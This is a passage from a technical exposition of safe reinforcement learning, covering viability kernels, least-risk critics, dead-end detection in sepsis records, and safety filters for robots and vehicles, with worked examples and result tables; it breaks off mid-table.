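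The data were still good enough to train a controller. One learning method reached the optimal average reward of 1.166 with data from either experiment, and another reached 1.164 and 1.132. However, BurnSim is deterministic and has only two state variables, and Hans and colleagues left high-dimensional problems and errors in the safety function to future work.

### Computing the viability kernel

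If the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states, an algorithm can find every state from which failure can be prevented, and it does not need a backup policy to do so. It starts with all permitted states and removes those from which every action leads outside the remaining set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove, and the remaining states form the viability kernel. The algorithm always stops because each round before the last removes at least one of the finitely many states.

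A car drives towards a wall along a line of squares. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves forward a number of squares equal to its new speed. It crashes if that number is greater than the number of free squares ahead. The table shows how many free squares a state must have to remain after each round of removal.

| Speed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
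|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Round 1 removes the states where even braking causes a crash in the next step. The state with speed 3 and two free squares remains after round 1, because the car can slow to 2 and use both squares. But the car is then at speed 2 with no free squares, a state removed in round 1, so round 2 removes the earlier state too. Round 3 removes the state with speed 4 and five free squares, because braking there leads to the state removed in round 2, and round 4 removes no further states.

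Bouguerra and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind for simulated robots, including one that couldn't stop and had to pass through narrow corridors. Earlier methods checked a small set of evasive manoeuvres, such as braking or circling, and labelled a state an inevitable collision state if all of them failed. If the manoeuvres are poorly chosen, these methods mislabel states from which the robot could avoid a collision, as happens with a poor backup policy. The algorithm instead removes states from a grid, so the manoeuvres don't have to be chosen by hand.

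Using a grid can introduce dangerous errors. If the computer rounds each next state to a nearby grid point, it may treat a state as safe even though the real robot would collide from there. It may also miss an obstacle that the robot hits between two time steps. Bouguerra and colleagues therefore built their grid from positions and speeds that the robot can reach exactly, and checked the paths between them for collisions.

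The calculation also gives the actions in each state that keep the robot in the kernel. The robot can choose whichever of these best serves its objective, and the calculation doesn't depend on that objective.

### What chance changes

Now suppose that braking on slide C returns the vehicle to the ledge one time in ten. C's least risk drops from 1 to 0.9. C is still supercritical, because no policy can guarantee survival, but it is no longer a dead end. This slight improvement in the brakes would silence an alarm that goes off only in dead ends, even though the vehicle would still fall nine times in ten.

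Fatemi, Killian and colleagues account for such cases when they calculate the lowest probability of a bad outcome after an action. They add the probabilities of failing at once, of entering a dead end, and of failing later despite the best possible choices. For driving fast on ledge B, the total was 0.3 with the old brakes, all from entering a dead end. With the new brakes, it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, all from failing later despite the best possible choices.

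The strict definition of a supercritical state has the opposite weakness. The bridge collapses in 1% of crossings no matter who drives, so a vehicle on it counts as supercritical, just like a vehicle on the slide. The table compares the labels, including a version of unviability that tolerates a 10% risk.

| Situation | Least risk | Supercritical? | Dead end? | Unviable at a 10% tolerance? | Goal unreachable? |
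|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge B | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| Lay-by, engine broken | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| On the bridge | 0.01 | yes | no | no | no |
| Slide C, brakes sometimes work | 0.9 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Slide C, no brakes | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use a tolerance of this kind in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They call a state viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They limit the time because they allow for unbounded noise, meaning that a random push can be arbitrarily strong. If every step carries the same small unavoidable risk, failure is certain in the long run, so no state would be viable without a time limit.

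Whether Eisele and colleagues label a state unviable depends on two chosen numbers, T and δ. They describe unviable states as those where failure is unavoidable "with high probability", but their formula can also include states where the best policy rarely fails. With δ = 0.05, a state is unviable even if the best policy survives 94 times in 100.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) sorts states into failed states, dead ends that lead to failure within a fixed number of steps, and safe states from which the right actions remove all risk. A vehicle on the bridge fits none of these groups. The scheme works for deterministic problems, where the lowest achievable risk of failure from any state is either 0 or 1.

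The removal procedure can find both supercritical states and dead ends in a finite problem with random outcomes. It keeps a state only if some action is certain to lead to the remaining set. The states it removes are the supercritical ones. To find the dead ends among them, it puts back every state from which some sequence of actions has any chance of reaching the kept set. The states still removed are the dead ends and the failure set.

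This calculation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If the brakes on C start to work half the time instead of one time in ten, the least risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but both labels stay the same. The labels can change only when some transition becomes possible or impossible, so they are more robust than the least risk but contain less information.

### When other agents share the road

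In the grid example, a car at speed 3 with two free squares ahead of a wall is doomed. If the wall is replaced by the back of a lorry, the least risk depends on how the lorry moves. If the lorry is certain to move forward one square per step, the car can slow to 2 and then to 1 without hitting it, so the least risk is 0. If the lorry moves with probability 0.5 at each step, the car, braking in the same way, crashes only when the lorry stays put for both steps, so the least risk is 0.25. If the lorry driver wants a collision, he can stop, and the car is doomed as it was with the wall.

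The positions, the speed and the car's brakes are the same in all these cases. Least risk is the minimum over the agent's own policies, with everyone else's behavior treated as part of the dynamics. So a danger that counts as a property of the state when only the car's policy can vary may still depend on another driver's policy.

Althoff, Althoff and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, study this problem for robots among pedestrians. They explain that a robot can't determine whether a state is an inevitable collision state without knowing what the pedestrians will do. Assuming the worst would make the robot stop and wait too often in a crowd. They therefore estimate a lower bound on the probability of a collision under the robot's best manoeuvre. In a deterministic setting, this bound equals 1 exactly in the inevitable collision states.

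Althoff and colleagues simulated a robot with three obstacles moving towards it. They estimated the risk at 40% if the obstacles ignored the robot and 18% if the obstacles tried to avoid it. They considered only braking manoeuvres and assumed that nobody was hostile, so the figures are specific to that model. The figures still show how much a state's risk can depend on assumptions about other people.

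If the others' movements are known in advance, the state can include the time, and the removal procedure applies again. But Bouguerra and colleagues found that the plain procedure then removes every state, because a computer can store only a limited stretch of time and every robot eventually runs past the end of it. In general, they could guarantee safety only up to a chosen time. They could guarantee it forever if the obstacles eventually stopped moving, or if they repeated their movements, as revolving doors do.

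An opponent in a game is neither predictable nor helpful. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four-legged robots play a touchdown game in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The relevant set of states is the largest one in which a robot can remain whatever its opponent does. The removal procedure therefore retains a state only if some action keeps the robot in the set for every possible reply. The gap behind the lorry would fail this test, although it is safe if the driver keeps moving.

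The game has far too many states for a grid, since each robot observes 62 numbers and controls 12 joints. Wu and colleagues instead trained a fallback policy and a safety critic against a simulated adversary, which was trained to make the robot fail. They did this before training the robot to score, and without using scoring as an objective. The resulting safety filter replaced the robot's proposed action when the critic rated it unsafe, both while the robot learned to play and during the matches.

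In the simulated game between two identical robots, the robots trained with this filter won 76.5% of their games, more than any of the eight alternatives, and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. The learned filter was only an approximation, since a perfect one would have prevented every violation from any state in the robust set. Against a human whose tactics the robot had not encountered in training, it avoided violations in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. Ten trials per role is a small sample, but the trials tested the filter against behaviour nobody had modelled, which is the situation a worst-case definition is meant for.

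## Learning the lowest risk a state allows

The removal procedure finds every state from which the agent can still prevent failure, but the computer must first list every possible state. For a robot that observes dozens of numbers at once, engineers instead train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the future risk of taking a given action in a given state.

### Taking the safest next action

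When action a leads from state s to s′, a critic for policy π moves its estimate for (s, a) towards the average risk of the actions that π might take next:

Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) ρ(s′, a′).

To learn least risk, the critic uses the smallest of these risks instead of their average:

min over a′ of ρ(s′, a′).

In both versions the target is 1 if s′ is a failure. Once the estimates settle, they satisfy

ρ*(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) ρ*(s′), where ρ*(s′) = min over a′ of ρ*(s′, a′) outside the failure set.

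The policy π no longer appears, so the agent can learn from drives by any mixture of policies, as long as together they try every action often enough in every state.

The new update also shows why least risk never exceeds the risk of any policy. Start both calculations from 0 and update them side by side. The minimum of several numbers is never greater than their average, so after every round the least-risk estimate is no higher than the estimate for π, and in the limit

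ρ*(s) ≤ ρ^π(s).

A state is safe if at least one policy never fails from it, so finding policies that do fail there, however many, cannot prove that it is unsafe.

When actions are continuous, like steering angles, the critic cannot compare them all. A second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk, and the critic uses that action in its target. The actor is a fallback policy, so in practice the critic estimates the risk of the best fallback policy that training has found. That risk may still be higher than the lowest the state allows.

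### Margins instead of probabilities

Control engineers usually learn a different quantity. They start from a margin l(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative exactly when s is a failure. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the corresponding equation for deterministic dynamics:

V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

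V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from s onwards. It is at least 0 exactly in the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

In the example of the car driving towards a wall along a line of squares, the margin is the number of free squares ahead. At speed 3 with five free squares, the car brakes to 2 and then to 1, and stops with two squares to spare, so V = 2. With three free squares it stops right at the wall, and V = 0. With two it ends up one square too far, and V = −1. The least risks of these states are 0, 0 and 1. When the outcome is certain, V therefore gives more information than the least risk, because it measures how close the car comes to crashing or how bad the crash is. However, V is not a probability, so a limit such as "at most 10%" has no meaning for it.

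Like the risk equation for the vehicle waiting in a lay-by, this one can have many solutions. For a car parked five squares from the wall, it becomes V = min{5, V}, which any number up to 5 solves, including −3, a value that would mark the car as doomed. Wang and colleagues mention another problem, which is that over an infinite horizon V may jump between neighbouring states. They suggest a discount factor as a remedy. The discounted version that deep-learning methods use is

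V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. In general, each update shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses at V to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point.

Discounting biases the value towards optimism. Suppose a vehicle without brakes rolls along a road with a margin of 5 metres until the road ends, after which its margin stays at −1. With n steps to go, the discounted value is 5 − 6γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is −0.4 one step before the end but +0.14 two steps before, so the vehicle is wrongly classed as safe. With γ = 0.99, the sign is correct up to 18 steps ahead. The discounted value is never below the true one, because each update mixes in the present margin, which can't be lower than the smallest margin from now on. Engineers therefore use a γ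 close to 1 and often require a value somewhat above 0.

### How the wrong critic closes a safe road

Suppose the mountain shortcut has two ledges in a row. On each ledge, driving slowly is harmless and driving fast causes a fatal slide with probability 0.3. On the first ledge, the vehicle can also pull into a lay-by and stay there. The table compares a critic that estimates the risk of always driving fast with one that estimates the lowest risk each state allows.

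| Action on the first ledge | Risk if the vehicle drives fast afterwards | Risk with the safest driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly onto the second ledge | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drive fast | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| Stop in the lay-by | 0 | 0 |

A safety filter with a limit of 0.2 that uses the "fast" critic permits only the lay-by. The vehicle therefore never reaches the goal, even though driving slowly on both ledges carries no risk. With the least-risk critic, the filter also rejects driving fast, but it lets the vehicle drive on slowly.

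The two critics would agree if there were only one ledge, because a critic evaluates a given first action and the policy affects only the actions after it. Here the 0.3 comes entirely from what the vehicle would do on the second ledge.

That number is wrong even for this vehicle while the filter is on. If the vehicle tried to drive fast on the second ledge, the filter would reject the action because of its 0.3 risk and make the vehicle drive slowly. The "fast" critic estimates the risk for a vehicle without a filter. The error also tends to last, because a vehicle that always stops in the lay-by never practises on the second ledge, so neither its driving there nor the estimate improves.

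### Recovery RL and DEA-RRL

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* raises this objection against an earlier and influential method, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). *Recovery RL* divides the agent into a task policy, which pursues only reward, and a recovery policy, which takes over when a violation seems likely. The agent learns about dangerous zones from recorded data before it starts on the task. In six simulated domains, *Recovery RL* traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the earlier methods tested, and about three times more efficiently on a physical robot.

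Recovery RL's critic, however, estimates the risk of following the task policy. Before training, that policy can't avoid hazards, so the critic rates almost every state as dangerous. A newer method, DEA-RRL, keeps separate task and recovery policies but trains the critic to estimate the recovery policy's risk. The recovery policy learns to minimise that estimate, which moves the estimate towards the lowest risk each state allows.

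The inequality between the two risks implies the paper's first theorem, which states that the filter with an exact least-risk critic permits every task policy it permits with Recovery RL's critic. Another theorem covers deterministic problems in which every dead end leads to failure within H steps. In these problems, an action that enters a dead end has a discounted risk of at least γᴴ, while an action that keeps the agent safe has a least risk of 0. With γ = 0.9 and H = 5, for example, any limit between 0 and 0.59 separates the two kinds of action. Recovery RL's critic would also keep the agent out of dead ends at such a limit, since its values are never lower than the least risk, but it may keep it out of some safe states as well.

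Learning the lowest risk from recorded data is difficult because the minimum is taken over all next actions, including some that nobody tried, and the critic may underestimate the risk of one of these. The minimum then selects that underestimate, and training passes it back to earlier states. DEA-RRL's critic therefore learns only from actions in the data and gives more weight to the safer ones. Its recovery policy may still try an unknown action when every known one is bad, since only an unknown action might work.

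The recorded data came from a million steps by an ordinary learning agent and a million random steps, from which the researchers kept only the 100 steps before each violation. The tests took place in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and any violation ended the episode.

| Environment | Return: Recovery RL | Return: DEA-RRL | Test violations: Recovery RL | Test violations: DEA-RRL | Training violations: Recovery RL | Training violations: DEA-RRL |
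|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 0% | 1.8% | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 4.3% | 9.1% | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 22.0% | 4.8% | 546 | 706 |

DEA-RRL got far more reward in three of the five environments, as one would expect if its filter blocks fewer safe paths. But it was not safer in every environment, because the trained agent violated constraints more often in two of them, and training produced more violations in DoggoGoal1, where the robot has four legs.

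The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update, because DEA-RRL also freezes its critic while the task policy learns, whereas Recovery RL keeps training its own. In an ablation, the researchers gave Recovery RL an update that looks for the safest action at every later step. This made it much less cautious, but it still intervened often and earned little reward, apparently because of errors in its estimates for untried actions. The gap therefore comes partly from the choice of next action in the update and partly from the handling of missing data.

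They also attached both filters to policies that had learned without any filter. One such policy in CarGoal1 had a return of 16.7 but violated the constraints in 73% of episodes. Either filter reduced the violation rate to about 3%, but Recovery RL's filter overrode 61% of the policy's actions and reduced the return to 0.1, while DEA-RRL's overrode 33% and left a return of 8.2. Recovery RL's critic had never been trained on this policy, so its values didn't apply to it, whereas a least-risk estimate doesn't depend on any task policy.

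### Dead ends in intensive-care records

Hospitals can't let an agent try treatments on patients to find the fatal ones. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues therefore looked for dead ends in existing records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The records contain 44 measurements, averaged over four-hour steps. The treatment at each step is one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Because one set of measurements is a poor guide to how a patient's condition will change, a network first summarises the patient's history so far as a state.

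Two more networks then each learn a value function without discounting. For the first, death has a reward of −1 and everything else 0, so the best achievable value, Q_D, is minus the lowest probability of death that any later treatment allows. For the second, recovery has a reward of +1, and the best value, Q_R, is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in death or discharge, exact values satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, which would make the second network redundant. But learned values contain errors, and a state is less likely to be wrongly judged hopeless when both networks' values indicate that it is.

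In theory, a dead end has Q_D = −1 under every treatment, but Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag at Q_D = −0.25 and Q_R = 0.75, and a yellow flag at −0.15 and 0.85. They chose the red thresholds to keep both false alarms and missed cases low. They judged each state by the median value over the 25 treatments rather than the best, because the best estimate may belong to a treatment that doctors rarely gave in that state. A red flag therefore means roughly that the median treatment carries an estimated 25% risk of death. This is a much weaker claim than that no treatment can help, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

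In tests on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom were in the training data, the networks' red flags clearly helped predict who would die. A day before death, more than 12% of the treatments given to the patients who died had a red flag, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Among the patients who died, 32.6% remained red-flagged for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of the survivors.

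Patient records are weaker as evidence of dead ends. They contain only what doctors did, so they can refute a dead end but never fully confirm one. Fatemi and colleagues report that 2.7% of the patients who died were already on an unavoidable path to death up to 48 hours earlier, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If both rates apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived. The five survivors were not in dead ends, but the eight deaths don't show that those patients were, since another treatment might have saved them.

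Fatemi and colleagues also compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died, aligning their records at each patient's first flag. Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated values and similar scores on a standard scale of organ failure, and afterwards they diverged. The treatments the patients received had worse estimated values than the best five of the 25, which Fatemi and colleagues take as a sign that better treatments were available. I find this the least convincing part of the study, because the top five of 25 noisy estimates will look better than a typical one even if all 25 treatments are equally good. Doctors may also choose aggressive treatments because they see a patient getting worse, and then the treatment predicts death without causing it. Fatemi and colleagues leave this confounding and tests in another hospital to later work.

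The definition of death is a further complication, because the final record of a patient who died may come hours or days before biological death. This can happen when the patient asks for treatment to stop or staff disconnect life support. The state just before such a decision then looks fatal partly because of the decision, which depends on the hospital's policy as well as the patient's condition.

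### An agent that can carry out the fallback

A fast vehicle on the second ledge is unprotected if someone switches the filter off, even though the least risk there is 0. A least-risk critic is therefore safe to act on only with its fallback policy and a mechanism that hands over control in time. Wang and colleagues describe the simplest such filter. It executes the proposed action if V is at least 0 in the next state, and otherwise the action with the highest safety value.

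The vehicle must also be physically able to do what the fallback demands. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car on a race track. They computed the car's largest safe set on a grid, taking its acceleration limits into account. They also used a standard control barrier function, which is a function that is non-negative on a proposed safe set and that some action can always keep from falling too fast. Because its formula ignored the acceleration limits, it relied on actions the car could not take, and the resulting set contained many states from which the car could not have stayed on the track.

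### Data for two kinds of driving

A policy also affects the learned risk through the training data. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Two cameras film the bag, and a learned model predicts what they would show after each action. The fallback policy trains inside this model, and the critic learns from the data this produces.

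A fallback policy does not need to drag or lift a bag, so its data contain very few of these actions. The critic must still judge them once a task policy controls the arm. Although the least-risk equation contains no policy, a network that approximates its solution is accurate only where it has had data. Nakamura and colleagues therefore took half of their training data from runs of a task policy. When they left these runs out, the filtered arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials, more often than with the mixed data.

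Their remedy brings the task policy back into the estimate. For the task runs, they store the next action the task policy took, and the critic uses that action in its target instead of the safest one. These runs make up half of the data, so the resulting value is a compromise between the lowest risk and the risk of the task policy.

Nakamura and colleagues also had to change how the margin was learned. People can easily label images as "spilled" or "not spilled", but a network trained on such labels gives nearly the same margin to all safe states, with a sudden drop where unsafe states begin. The critic then can't be used to rank two safe actions by how close they come to a spill. They penalised steep changes in the margin, which requires no extra labels. The filter could then search for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one instead of switching to the fallback.

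In 60 trials from three starting positions, the unfiltered arm spilled in 62% and succeeded in 38%. All the filters prevented every spill. With the switching filter, the arm still succeeded in only 38% of trials because it mostly stalled where it would have spilled. The new filter raised the success rate to 80%.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite gap, a shortage of data from the fallback policy. Most of its data come from a task policy that acts through the filter, but the critic's target depends on what would happen if the fallback policy took over in the next state. *FAITH* therefore gives the fallback policy control on some training runs. The critic learns from these runs, but the task policy learns only from data collected while it was in control.

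One test can be checked by hand. An object moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. It must stay within distance 1 of the centre, but it is rewarded for moving towards distance 2. An object at position p moving outwards at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it can stay safe only if p + v²/2 ≤ 1. From p = 0.5 and v = 1, it can stop exactly at the limit, but from p = 0.8 and v = 0.8, it overshoots by at least 0.12 whatever it does. The method kept the object safe every time it started in a state where safety was possible, and the boundary it learned was close to this formula in the states the object visited.

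Without the fallback runs, the safety rate there fell from 100% to 84%. The standard deviation was 28 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On a car task from Safety Gym, the rate fell from 100% to 98%.

Zhang and colleagues' filter, a network that corrects the proposed action, also handles states in which no safe action exists. In training, it receives a small penalty for changing the action and a large one for any predicted harm above the limit. If every action causes harm, the large penalty still steers the filter towards the action that causes the least. The margin form still ranks the actions in such a state, whereas least risk is 1 for all of them and cannot distinguish between them.

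Zhang and colleagues used this method on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that must keep out of an area reserved for a person. In ordinary walking, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of the return. When a strong push made it impossible to stay both upright and clear of the area, the robot fell away from the person. Across the push trials, it stayed out in 85.5% of runs, only slightly more than the 84.5% achieved with the best simpler filter, and it earned less reward. They also showed the controller on a real robot but did not measure how often it succeeded.

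### When a filter costs no performance

A filter changes the effects of the task policy's actions. On the car task, Zhang and colleagues trained one policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards. Its return was 9.0, compared with 19.2 for a policy that had learned with the filter in place. When they froze a finished filter and trained a new task policy through it, the return was 18.5, with no violations. Much of the apparent loss in return from enforcing safety in this task therefore came from using a policy that had never learned how the filter would respond.

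*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions a safety filter does not reduce performance. An action counts as safe if every state it may lead to lies in the largest set of states in which the agent can remain without ever failing. The filter must be perfect, meaning that it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. Training must start inside the set, the dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time, and the same filter must stay in place after training.

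An agent behind a perfect filter executes only safe actions, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them and the policy earns its full return. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best safe return without it, and an algorithm that finds the best policy in the filtered world has also found the best safe policy in the original one.

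This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of failure and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their example allows failure half the time, whereas Oh and colleagues require a failure probability of 0. When no failure is acceptable, the agent has no allowed risk to divide between situations, so whether an action is safe doesn't depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere. However, this requirement rules out even a single crossing of the bridge.

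The condition that the filter leave safe actions alone is just as important. On the two ledges, a filter with the "fast" critic rejects the slow drive onto the second ledge. The best policy under this filter stops in the lay-by, so more training cannot recover the lost deliveries.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks, using two filters built on the same learned fallback policy. One filter relies on the critic's value. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of the two comparison methods, which had no filter. The other filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car stops without a violation. It had no violations in any of the five training runs on either task. With both filters, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the comparison methods. These results agree with the theorem but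 don't test it exactly, because neither filter is perfect and nobody knows the best safe return.

The simulating filter works because the lowest risk a state allows can't exceed the risk of following the fallback policy from that state. If the fallback policy brings the car safely to rest, the state's lowest risk is 0, even if the critic's value there is wrong. The filter needs a simulator that predicts the car's motion accurately, and like the test that Hans and colleagues used, it is too cautious when the fallback policy is poor.

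## Grading the states that can still be saved

Suppose the mountain road crosses a plain and then narrows to a ledge. On the plain, the vehicle is safe however it steers, but on the ledge only one of ten steering positions keeps it from falling. A perfect fallback policy keeps the vehicle safe in both places, so both have a least risk of 0. But if a gust of wind sets the steering at random, the vehicle falls nine times in ten on the ledge and never on the plain.

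Least risk doesn't capture this difference because it is defined for an agent that carries out the best action exactly. Control engineers do grade safe states, using a margin V that measures how close the agent comes to failure when it makes no mistakes. Mani and colleagues grade states by the number of steps that separate them from harm. Neither number measures how many of the actions available now would be fatal.

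### Counting the viable actions

Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, count the actions that are not. They assume deterministic dynamics and call a state-action pair viable if the action leads to a state in the viability kernel, from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. Their safety measure Λ(s) is the number of viable actions in s. If the action is a continuous quantity such as thrust, Λ(s) is the length of the viable range, and with several controls it is an area or a volume. They also give each action the measure of the state it leads to:

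Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(s′).

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Badri-Spröwitz, 2018) finds the viable pairs for known dynamics by applying the removal procedure to single actions as well as states. Λ is the number of actions left in each state.

The car drives along a line of squares towards a wall and can brake, keep its speed or accelerate.

| Speed | Free squares | Least risk | Margin V | Viable actions Λ |
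|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two extra squares at speed 3 raise the margin from 0 to 2, but the driver must still brake at once. The last two rows have the same margin, but the slower car can safely take any action, while the faster one can't safely accelerate.

Heim and colleagues illustrate the measure with a spaceship that hovers above the ground. It has five states, numbered from the top down, and gravity is stronger near the ground. At each step the ship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or let itself fall. States 1 to 3 are viable. In state 5 the ship has crashed. In state 4 it has not crashed yet, but it can't avoid doing so, which means that every action there leads straight to 5. (If some action kept the ship in 4, it could repeat that action forever, and 4 would be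 viable.)

State 3 has Λ(3) = 1. The ship can no longer climb to 1 or 2, so its one viable action keeps it in 3. Suppose a fault replaces the chosen action with a random one in 30% of steps. Two of the three actions are fatal, so each step carries a risk of 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, and the ship survives ten steps with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Without the fault, the least risk of state 3 is 0.

Λ doesn't depend on a policy or a goal, but it depends on the list of actions. In a state where only braking helps, adding a second, identical brake pedal would raise Λ from 1 to 2 without making the car safer. Λ also treats all errors as equally likely. If a driver's hand usually slips by only a few degrees, one broad range of safe steering angles is more forgiving than several narrow ranges with the same total width.

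### Learning the measure from crashes

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics can learn Λ_Q by trial and error. When an action leads to a failure, the agent sets its estimate for that action to 0. Otherwise it sets the estimate to the number of actions in the new state that have estimates above 0.

Only failures provide true values, and these spread backwards. Once the spaceship has tried all three actions in state 4, its count for 4 is 0. Any action that drops it from 3 to 4 then gets an estimate of 0 the next time the ship tries it. Heim and colleagues prove that with endless random sampling of all state-action pairs, the estimates for all unviable pairs converge to 0 in this way. Their proof for finite problems first covers states at most one step from failure, then those at most two steps away, and so on.

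For the viable pairs, the estimates must also start too high. Suppose every estimate in state 3 starts at 0. Each time the ship hovers, it returns to state 3, where no action counts as viable, so the estimate for hovering stays at 0. The update has more than one stable solution, and the correct one is the largest. Estimates that start too high approach it from above.

Both conditions are impractical for a real machine, because an agent that assumes untried actions are viable will crash often. Heim and colleagues therefore estimate Λ_Q with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values for untried actions from the results of similar ones and gives the variance of each prediction. They treat the probability that an action's value is below 0 as the probability that the action isn't viable.

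The agent then works with two sets of state-action pairs. The optimistic set, which the agent uses to count viable actions, contains every pair whose Λ_Q is above 0 with at least modest confidence. The cautious set requires more confidence and can also require Λ_Q to be above some minimum λ. The agent takes the action in the cautious set with the highest variance, because it will learn the most from it. If the cautious set contains no action for the current state, the agent takes the action most likely to belong to it.

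For example, an action might have a predicted Λ_Q of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Its value then has an 84% probability of being above 0 and a 69% probability of being above 0.5. If the optimistic set requires 60% confidence in a value above 0, and the cautious set requires 80% confidence in a value above 0.5, the agent counts the action as viable but doesn't try it. This caution reduces crashes, but the agent may never learn about parts of the viable set, so the proof of convergence no longer applies.

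The first simulation used a spaceship with a continuous position s, where larger values are closer to the ground at s = 2. The position changes at the rate

0.1 + tanh(0.75s) − a,

where a is the thrust, which can't exceed 0.5. Beyond s ≈ 0.56, gravity is stronger than full thrust, so the ship is doomed in about 72% of the positions between 0 and 2. Exactly at this boundary, only full thrust prevents a crash. A single value has length 0, so Λ is 0 there even though the state is viable, which is a small flaw in the continuous version of the measure.

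Heim and colleagues deliberately gave the agent a bad starting estimate, in which most of the optimistic set was unviable. After 250 samples, the estimate had nearly converged to the true measure. About 20 of those samples (8%) had ended in failure.

The second simulation modelled a runner as a weight on a springy leg. The state was the share of the runner's energy due to its height at the top of each stride, and the action was the angle at which the leg landed. Heim and colleagues based part of the Gaussian process's prior on a model whose spring was 20% too soft, and started the agent near a known stable gait. After 500 samples, again with 8% failures, the agent had found most of the viable set and erred on the cautious side.

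The failures clustered along one edge, where Λ drops abruptly because some combinations of state and action are physically impossible. Along the other edges, Λ shrinks gradually, and the agent could infer where the viable set ended with few or no failures. This gradual decrease is a practical advantage over least risk, which jumps from 0 to 1 without warning at every edge in a deterministic problem.

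The results are for small problems, each with one state variable and one action. Heim and colleagues could compute the true measure by brute force, which helped them choose settings for the Gaussian process. They don't report how often an agent without the measure would have failed, so we can't tell from the 8% how many failures the measure prevented. They name scaling to more dimensions as a central challenge, along with old samples that contain outdated estimates and interfere with new ones.

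### Why adding up Λ misjudges policies

Heim and colleagues write that an agent in a state with Λ above some level λ can stay above that level indefinitely. This is true for λ = 0, because every viable state has an action that leads to another viable state. It doesn't follow from the definition for higher levels, because a state may have three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one. To guarantee that the agent can stay above a higher λ, an engineer would have to treat all states at or below λ as failures and run the removal procedure again.

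The obvious way to look further ahead is to add up Λ, or its logarithm, over all the states a policy visits. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, explain why this fails and propose a measure based on entropy instead. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s).

A policy's entropy in state s is 0 if it always takes the same action there and ln n if it chooses among n actions with equal probability. A policy that never takes an unviable action has only Λ(s) actions to choose from, so its entropy can't exceed ln Λ(s).

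In their counterexample, policy π₁ moves from state S1 to S2, and π₂ moves from S1 to S3. Disturbances can push an agent following either policy into the less favourable state S4, but π₁'s path offers more chances to avoid or delay this. The two policies nevertheless score as equally robust under the sum of ln Λ, because S3 has an additional action that leads to S4, and this action improves π₂'s score.

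The same thing happens on a mountain with two roads, one through a meadow and one through a wood.

| Place | Viable actions | Where the viable actions lead |
|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 3 of 3 | all to the plain |
| Wood | 3 of 3 | one to the plain, two to the ledge |
| Plain | 3 of 3 | all to a safe end of the journey |
| Ledge | 1 of 3 | to a safe end of the journey |

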